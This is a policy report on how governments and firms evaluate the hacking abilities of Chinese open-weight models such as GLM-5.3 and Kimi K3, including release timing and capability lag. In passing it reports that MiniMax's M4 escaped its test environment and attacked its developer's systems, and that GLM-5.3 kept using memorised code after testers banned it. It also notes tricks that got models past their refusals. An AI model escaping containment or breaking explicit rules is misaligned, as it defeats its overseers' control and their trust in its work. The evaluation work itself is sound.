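### What developers do before publishing

Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax have all described steps to make their open releases safer, but outsiders have confirmed little about what those steps achieved.

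GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai made every improvement through post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a finished product. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. Axios reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so the surprise can only have been about how far the skill would go. On CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, more than double GLM-5.2's score but well below Fable 5's 78.0%.

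During the two-week delay, Z.ai worked with selected security partners, who used the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai could not have kept up such a system because, as it acknowledged, it would have no control over how people changed or used the weights once they were public.

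CAISI and Anthropic have since tested GLM-5.3's hacking skills, but their results do not show what the two weeks of safety work changed. To measure that, an outsider would need the weights from before and after the work, and Z.ai published only one set.

Z.ai also tightened the licence for GLM-5.3. It had released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, and SemiAnalysis quotes the company's promise of "no regional limits". Xataka reports that GLM-5.3's licence requires a safety review for hosting providers with revenue above $10 billion. This could influence how large cloud companies offer the model, but it does not cover smaller hosts or restrain a criminal who downloads the files.

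Moonshot instead changed the training itself. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw the model's ability to exploit flaws rise steadily as post-training increased. It traced the rise to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

The company then measured the effect on an unpublished internal test. The model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled version and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice, with the program's defences switched on. The table combines scores from IT之家 and from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

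| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's internal test (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |

By these figures, the cuts doubled the share of hacking tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many as K3 had three months earlier. Maier also says that 81% is high for a model anyone can download.

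In its defence, Moonshot claims that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. When it introduced the model, the company said it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reported. On the internal test, the cuts also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it.

The ExploitBench scores mostly fit Moonshot's claim. IT之家 reports 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai's August results list 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.0% for Fable 5. The two companies ran their tests separately, so differences of two or three points mean little. The comparison with other open models is less reassuring, because K3.1 Pro is 20 points ahead of GLM-5.3 and IT之家's table has no ExploitBench score for DeepSeek's model. Moonshot may therefore have raised the level of hacking skill available in open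 weights, as measured by this test, though perhaps not alone.

Even with better measurement, a principle of this kind would let the hacking ability of open models keep rising for as long as the best closed models improve, because each developer only has to stay behind somebody else. A fixed limit on what an open model may do would prevent this, but Moonshot has not proposed one.

No one had independently verified either of Moonshot's two main figures when it launched the model. Since 4 November, outsiders have been able to run their own exploit tests on the released version, but they still cannot check the 90.5% figure because Moonshot has never shared the version without the cuts. The ranking site Agent Arena placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users. This ranking is some evidence of the model's general usefulness,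 but it does not measure the effect of the cuts.

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, has promised the most checking before it publishes M4's weights. Mediasat reports that the company reduced some of the public version's cyber capabilities and will offer a separate Cyber edition to security research institutions that meet its requirements. MiniMax reported that M4 had escaped its test environment during development and attacked the company's own systems. It hopes to publish the weights after internal and third-party reviews, but it does not seem to have named the third-party reviewer or said whether it would publish the findings. The third-party review could be valuable if the reviewer can delay the release, but it would be closer to paid advice if MiniMax alone decides how to act on the results.

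Reducing a skill through training has one clear advantage over a filter on the developer's servers, because people who download the weights can leave out the filter but still get the model with the reduced skill. However, someone with the weights, enough chips and public examples of exploits could train some of the skill back in, and none of the three companies has shown how much that would cost.

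### What governments can do with the interval

When a developer offers a model as a service before releasing its weights, a government learns roughly when the weights will appear and can use the finished model without asking the developer for an arrangement. It had neither advantage with R1. At least one evaluator seems to have tested Kimi K3 in this interval, since Forkast described the results of hacking tests while the weights were still unreleased. Testing through the service is also easier than running the weights. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, so running them requires a large cluster of chips.

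The first problem is time. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights were released. The intervals before the weights of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were released were 11 to 14 days. At the pace of the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI would have finished assessing each one only after its weights were public. A quick screening for the most dangerous skills could fit into two weeks if the testers were ready on the first day. By comparison, an American developer that uses the procedure in Executive Order 14409 may give the government up to 30 days before even its trusted partners get the model.

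Access during the interval has not been dependable either. Moonshot closed new subscriptions to K3 for part of it, so an agency without an account could have been unable to test the model then. Z.ai's access programme for GLM-5.3 was limited to selected security partners, and it is unclear how much access other users had before the weights came out. GLM-5.4 launched in Z.ai's chat service and coding products but without an API. Testers usually run a model on the same hacking task many times with automated tools, which is much harder through a chat window. Whatever they type also goes to the developer's servers, as it did with DeepSeek's preview.

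An interval between a model's launch and the release of its weights also gives no warning of the launch itself. Officials get the model on the same day as customers, who may include a hacker. This risk is smaller than after the weights come out, because the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts while the model runs only on its own computers or a partner's. But if a model has found serious flaws in widely used software, defenders need time to repair them before strangers can use it. Advance notice could provide that time. The interval helps only with flaws that defenders manage to fix before people can run the model without supervision.

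The developer can also shorten the interval whenever it likes. Moonshot and Z.ai kept their dates for K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, so a government could reasonably put some trust in the next announced date, but it would have no agreement to invoke if the company published a week early. Z.ai has set no date for GLM-5.4. That model's interval may turn out to be the longest so far and still be less useful for planning than K3's 11 days, because the weights could be released any day.

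Finally, a developer may publish weights that differ from those of the model officials tested. Z.ai strengthened GLM-5.3's controls between launching the model and publishing its weights, so the published version may well have refused more requests than the launch version. A published version can also block fewer dangerous requests, because the filters a developer puts around a model it hosts need not come with the download. MiniMax has yet to publish M4's weights, and the reviews could lead it to change the model again.

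Testers would therefore have to repeat their most important tests on the published files. By then, many other people would have the files too. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month and listed 37 compressed versions and three that other users had trained further.

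## How governments test a model they were not shown

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before its weights were due, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills. This seems to be the only time either institute has published a test of an outside developer's model before the weights came out. More often, one of them downloads the weights once they are public, tests the model for some weeks and then publishes. No one has disclosed any help from the developers with either kind of test.

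### Obtaining the model

An agency without a notice arrangement can pay to use a model through a hosted service, or wait for the developer to release the weights and run them itself. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's API or other companies that host the model. CAISI warns that tests through those services might give different results, especially on safeguards. Running the weights on its own servers also keeps an agency's test questions from the developer.

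CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. A setup mistake can make a model look weaker than it is. To rule one out, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one in graduate-level science and one in competition mathematics, and reproduced Z.ai's results.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, so they presumably used a hosted version. They ran only some of their cyber tests and attributed this to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" without explaining further.

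GLM-5.4 is harder still to test because it has neither public weights nor an API. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that Z.ai offers it through its Coding Plan subscription, and Mynavi News describes plans with usage limits. One run of the network attack test that the institutes used on Kimi K3 can use 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agency would probably need many subscriptions, or Z.ai's cooperation, to run that test properly.

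### Choosing the tests

Developers publish their own scores at launch but choose which tests to report. Before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of nine benchmarks so that it could not select them to suit a conclusion. Two of the nine used questions that are not public. In one of these, PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

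DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, compared with 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a public test of graduate-level science, the three models scored 90%, 91% and 96%. Most strong models now do well on that test, so it separates them poorly. A developer may also have trained on public questions without meaning to. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, an older model.

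The same thing happened with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI measured it as significantly below the earlier Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Even an accurate score can depend on an unusual rule. *GLM-5.3*, a review of the later release, points out that Z.ai adjusted the time limit on one hacking test for each model's speed instead of using ordinary clock time.

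Private companies often publish before governments do, and their findings can be more alarming. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported on 25 June, nine days after GLM-5.2's weights came out, that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found the model on a par with leading American models in tests of investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI later tested it on building attacks and solving hacking puzzles, and placed it below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The difference in tasks may explain much of this disagreement.

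### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model can fail a test because it lacks the skill, or because the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Testers therefore try to bring out its best performance, a practice called elicitation. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a standard program for running commands and followed Z.ai's recommended settings. It also used Z.ai's suggested wording for mathematics questions, without which scores were 5–10% lower.

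Z.ai had published the useful advice in this case, but when a developer keeps such advice to itself, outsiders have to work it out by trial and error. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro probably underestimated both models slightly, because the institute did not optimise its setup for them. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

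CAISI compares models across many tests by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

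### What only the developer can supply

The clearest advantage of a developer's help is that a government can test a version of the model without safeguards. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are the filters and other controls around a model, which ordinary customers cannot remove.

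A downloaded model comes without such filters, so testers mainly have to deal with the refusals its developer trained into it. They could remove those too by altering the weights, but CAISI did not do this for GLM-5.2 and describes its misuse results as a lower bound. Leaving the refusals in place probably mattered little for hacking, because although GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without giving a reason.

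The omission may matter more for biology, because GLM-5.2 did refuse some sensitive questions, though fewer than the American models. CAISI's biology test measured whether the model answered and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct. The test therefore cannot show whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

Testers also lack details of the training. If they knew what data the developer had used, they could check whether it included their test questions. Earlier versions of the model would help them identify which stage of training produced a dangerous skill.

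### From release to published assessment

Without pre-release access, government testers can start work on a model only after its public release. The table shows the number of days from a model's launch to the first dated government assessment.

| Model | Launch | Assessment published | Days | Weights already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 253 | Yes |
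| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI, 12 December 2025 | 36 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Probably April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | Probably 30 or fewer | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | By 14 June 2026 | CAISI, 17 July 2026 | At least 33 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 7 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, 30 October 2026 (CAISI's date unconfirmed) | 77 | Yes |
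| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | None known by early December | Open | Not applicable |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | None known by early December | Open | Not applicable |

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's R1 eight months after anyone could download the model, but that delay is weak evidence of how fast CAISI can work. The evaluation responded to America's AI Action Plan, which appeared only in July 2025. It also covered two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, and used 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

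CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release, but the delay probably did little harm. CAISI found that the model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and that a month after release it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

The launch date of DeepSeek V4 Pro is an inference. UK AISI describes the model as five months newer than Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, and CAISI tested it in April. This suggests that the model launched in April, at most a month before CAISI tested it.

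CAISI also lost time after it finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July. According to its announcement, it published the assessment on 17 July. The assessment was correct that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release, but Moonshot had launched a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, the day before publication.

*GLM-5.3* dates the release of the model's weights to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline, so testers had 11 days between launch and release instead of the two weeks outsiders had expected. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation on 30 October, more than two months after the weights were released. The institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, which is consistent with Z.ai's claim.

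CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.3. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites the agency's view that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far. The story is about a private test that other outlets covered on 30 October, so CAISI had probably published its view by about the end of October, but the exact delay is unconfirmed.

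These delays do not follow a steady trend. The seven days for Kimi K3 show what two institutes can do with a short list of tests, but neither has publicly repeated that speed. Working that quickly also limited the scope. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking, while the full report on GLM-5.2 covered mathematics, science, software, biology and resistance to hijacking.

CAISI's results can also serve a political purpose. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". Readers could reasonably wonder whether the agency was under pressure to find Chinese models weak. UK AISI's results give some reassurance, because it used its own tasks and also found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks. But the two institutes work together closely, so its results are not fully independent confirmation.

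### The joint test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The table gives the results. The American models' average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's count of full exploits come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
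| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It must then build the most powerful attack it can.

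The score counts how many of up to 16 milestones the model reaches for each flaw. The early ones include reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. Later the model must read and write the program's memory at will, then take control of what the program does next. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached 32% of all these milestones, which does not mean that it broke a third of the targets. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading American models achieved it on almost half of the tasks.

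The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. It completed the attack once, so the other nine attempts reached about step 15 on average.

One success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the simulated attack, but ten attempts are too few to show how often. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the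 designers had built in a path for it to follow.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The American models had their system-level safeguards off, while their public versions have them on. The table therefore compares what the models can do. The gap in how much they would help a criminal may be smaller, and a stronger closed model that refuses to build an attack could be less useful than Kimi K3.

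The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, but used more tasks in more areas for other models, so they gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. Even that margin may be too narrow, because the statistical method assumes that one number can describe a model's skill at every kind of hacking. A model that was unusually bad at attacking browsers but good at attacking websites would get too low an estimate, and more ExploitBench runs would not correct it.

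Small differences between scores should also be treated with caution. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report and 24% in the joint assessment. That difference is larger than the error CAISI reported, so the setup may have changed. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is larger, and the network test supports it. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is far larger than a setup change of that size could explain.

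### Irregular and A Security

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran Kimi K3 on its own computers. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests. Kimi K3 did well on the first, which consists of short technical tasks such as forging certificates and exploiting browsers. On CyScenarioBench, where a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, it was the first open-weight model to achieve a verified success in Irregular's tests; GLM-5.2 had none. On the third, which involves finding new vulnerabilities in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but verified none.

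GLM-5.3 then did better on CyScenarioBench, completing 3 of 13 scenarios at least once and refusing none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. The scenarios were not identical, so the completion rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide.

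Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 could use memorised code to help find planted flaws, a problem that could affect many other tests. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory. A model that has memorised the original program can look for what has changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. The memorised code sometimes gave an early clue and sometimes only supported what GLM-5.3 had already found. In another test, Irregular explicitly banned using memorised code, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly used it.

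Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, and cutting off internet access does not prevent this. Memory could also raise scores on ExploitBench, because V8's code and many of its past flaws are public. Nobody seems to have measured how much memory helped Kimi K3 or the American models on that benchmark.

A Security, an Israeli company, published results on 23 November that look very different. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company compared GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The models attacked web applications that A Security generated for the test, each set containing 14 planted vulnerabilities. DeepSeek's model found 93% of them in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 86% per run, and the other closed models found fewer. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every vulnerability at least once across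 three runs.

With 14 vulnerabilities in a set, the gap between 93% and 86% is one vulnerability. The test therefore supports the claim that these open models can compete at this job more strongly than the claim that DeepSeek's is the best at it. It also suggests that GLM-5.3's skill does not come only from memory, since the applications did not exist when the models were trained.

Much of the disagreement with the government results probably comes from the kind of work the models were given. A Security gave them 100 leads to follow, so they did not have to plan a long attack from the beginning. They also worked inside A Security's own system of four cooperating agents, while CAISI uses a simpler standard program. Good tools can make up for some of a model's weakness in planning. UK AISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which came closer to the best closed models on short tasks than on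 long network attacks, though the institute considers its evidence from the network attacks weaker.

The two tests also used different comparison models. A Security included none from Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview had the highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report. If A Security used the ordinary commercial versions of the closed models, safeguards may also have reduced what those models found. These differences don't make either test wrong, but a minister who read only one would get a misleading impression of Chinese open models.

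Rankings by ability leave out price. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed finding in A Security's test, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3, which is also open, cost $10.49, within the closed models' range. These figures exclude parts of a full scan, and the prices came from different sources. UK AISI also estimated a lower cost for DeepSeek, at about $1.19 for a full-length network attack with V4 Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At DeepSeek's price, an attacker can afford many failed attempts, although these may alert the defenders of a real network.

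### What a test can still change

The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. In principle, officials could have used that time to ask Moonshot for a delay or to warn the companies most at risk. Moonshot published on 27 July as planned, and there is no public sign that either government asked it to wait. The results gave them only a moderate reason to ask, since Kimi K3 was well behind models already in use.

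Four days is also very little time for defence. An organisation might restrict access to an exposed system in that time, but replacing old software across a hospital network takes far longer. The test was more useful for judging how serious the risk was. When ministers had to respond to R1 in January 2025, they had little more to go on than benchmark scores and a falling stock market. In July 2026, they had evidence within a week that Kimi K3 could attack weak networks but had failed to produce a full browser exploit.

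A test can still be useful after a model's weights are public. Companies can use the results to decide whether to adopt the model, and GLM-5.3's tendency to break explicit rules is a good reason to limit what it may do unsupervised. Companies that host a model can add filters, which matters for a model as large as Kimi K3 because few people have enough chips to run it themselves. Defenders can also prepare for the attacks the model is good at carrying out, or use the model to search their own systems for flaws.

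Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no test result can bring back the copies, and the people most likely to misuse the model can avoid any host that filters it. A reassuring result can also go out of date while the original weights stay the same, because other people can train the model further, remove its refusals or build better tools around it. The first test therefore shows roughly the least that the model can do. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were public, on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Repeat testing of an open-weight model needs to continue for as long as people use the model.

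## What notice from the leading developers reveals about the rest

When governments tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, customers could already use both models. Early access to American models can also help governments prepare for models they haven't been shown, because outside developers have usually reached the same abilities some months later. The amount of warning depends on whether participating developers reach new abilities first and how quickly the others catch up.

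### Two counts of coverage

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the scores it published in May 2026, nine models set a new record between April 2025 and April 2026. When several models beat the old record on the same day, this count includes only the highest-scoring one.

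| Release | Record-setting model | Developer | ECI | Agreement with the US government at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.3 | Yes |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 | None known |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | Yes |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.5 | None known |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | Yes |
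| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | Yes |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 | None known |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | Yes |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | Yes |

All nine came from developers that participate today. Only six came from a developer that had an agreement with the US government at the time, because Google DeepMind and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. UK AISI may have seen Grok 4 or the Gemini models early, but there seems to be no full public list of the models it has tested before release. An agreement also does not prove that officials examined a particular model. Anthropic is missing from the table because its Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.6 points lower.

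Small leads on the index mean little because Epoch's margin of error for each model spans about ten points. Grok 4, for example, beat o3 by less than 0.2 points. An outside developer came closest to the record in late July 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was 1.6 points behind Grok 4, so the two may have been level. GPT-5 widened the gap 13 days later.

Counting the best open-weight model over time gives the opposite result.

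| Release | Best open-weight model so far | Developer | ECI | Points behind the best model of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (revised) | DeepSeek | 142.2 | 5.1 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (revised) | Alibaba | 145.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 | 7.0 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 148.2 | 6.0 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 149.9 | 7.8 |
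| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.6 | 6.1 |

All six came from Chinese developers, none of them known to have had an arrangement with the US or British government. (Epoch's table leaves GLM-5.1's availability blank. Without that model, all five would still be from Chinese developers.) OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, but it scored 140.8, less than DeepSeek's revised R1 from May.

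Governments therefore get notice of nearly every model that first reaches a new level of ability, but of almost none of the releases that put that level into weights anyone can download. The developers that give notice can show a government what AI will soon be able to do. The government has to infer from this when models with the same abilities will be available to download, and so can no longer be withdrawn.

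### Warning time

Officials who test a leading model before release learn that some task, such as attacking a browser, is now within reach of AI. They can expect other developers to reach the same level later and can ask companies to repair the weak points first. Suppose that a leading developer gives notice n before releasing its model, and that an outside developer releases an equally capable one L after that. The government's warning of the outside model is then

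W = n + L

where L is the capability lag. The table works this out for a leader that gives the full 30 days allowed under Executive Order 14409.

| Capability lag (L) | Notice (n) | Warning (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (213 days) | 30 days | 243 days, or about 8 months |
| 4 months (122 days) | 30 days | 152 days, or about 5 months |
| Near zero | 30 days | About 30 days |
| Outside developer 2 months ahead (−61 days) | 30 days | −31 days, so no warning |

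In the last case, the outside model comes out a month before the leader gives notice. If the outside developer were ahead by less than 30 days, the formula would still give a few days of warning, but officials could do little with them. If no leader were working on the same ability, officials would have no notice to learn from.

If the outside developer lags by four months, notice provides only a fifth of the government's warning, and if it lags by seven months, about an eighth. The rest comes from the lag itself, and the government would have it even if it first heard of the leading model on the day of its release. As the lag shrinks, notice makes up a larger share of the warning, but the total warning gets shorter.

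Pre-release access to a version without safeguards also helps officials judge what an open-weight model of the same strength could do.

If the outside developer first launches its model as a service, the release interval adds time before the weights come out (11 days for Kimi K3). But a developer may give fewer than 30 days' notice or none, and testing uses up part of the warning.

### Estimates of the lag

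Most estimates of L count the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first closed model that did about as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 was released, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is for a score of 51, and Z.ai could need much longer to reach 60.

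UK AISI made its estimate in July 2026, using 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated network attacks. The short tasks range from problems for a data analyst with little security knowledge to problems for specialists with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older.

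The institute concluded from these comparisons that open models were 4 to 7 months behind. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro, which did worse on the main network attack than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. A model can stall in a long attack because it lacks hacking skill or because it plans badly, and the institute could not tell which was the cause.

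Andrew Strait, another official at the institute, had been slightly less worried a few weeks earlier. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quotes his view in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind.

The lag in general ability seems to have grown slightly. Epoch AI put it at an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, in October 2025, and by May 2026 put the average since January at four months and 8 points. A one-month change is too small to mean much, because a tiny difference in a model's score can change its lag by months. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00, and came out eight months after it. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, the first closed model in Epoch's table to beat it would have been Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been under five months.

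CAISI found different lags for GLM-5.2 depending on the ability it measured. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind leading American systems, The Straits Times reports.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, six to seven months. It bases that figure on a separate hacking index, which Epoch AI builds from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. The difference between the two estimates matters because a large jump in hacking ability came with Claude Mythos Preview. Counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, CAISI's four-month estimate gives mid-April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while Epoch AI's gives January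 or February, before the jump.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of 2025 | Hacking, several open models | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
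| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Older comparisons suggest how much the lag has shortened since 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Meta's Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1-preview after four months, though according to the paper it did not fully catch up.

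### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model was far better at building attacks than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 almost never developed an exploit on its own. In one experiment, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

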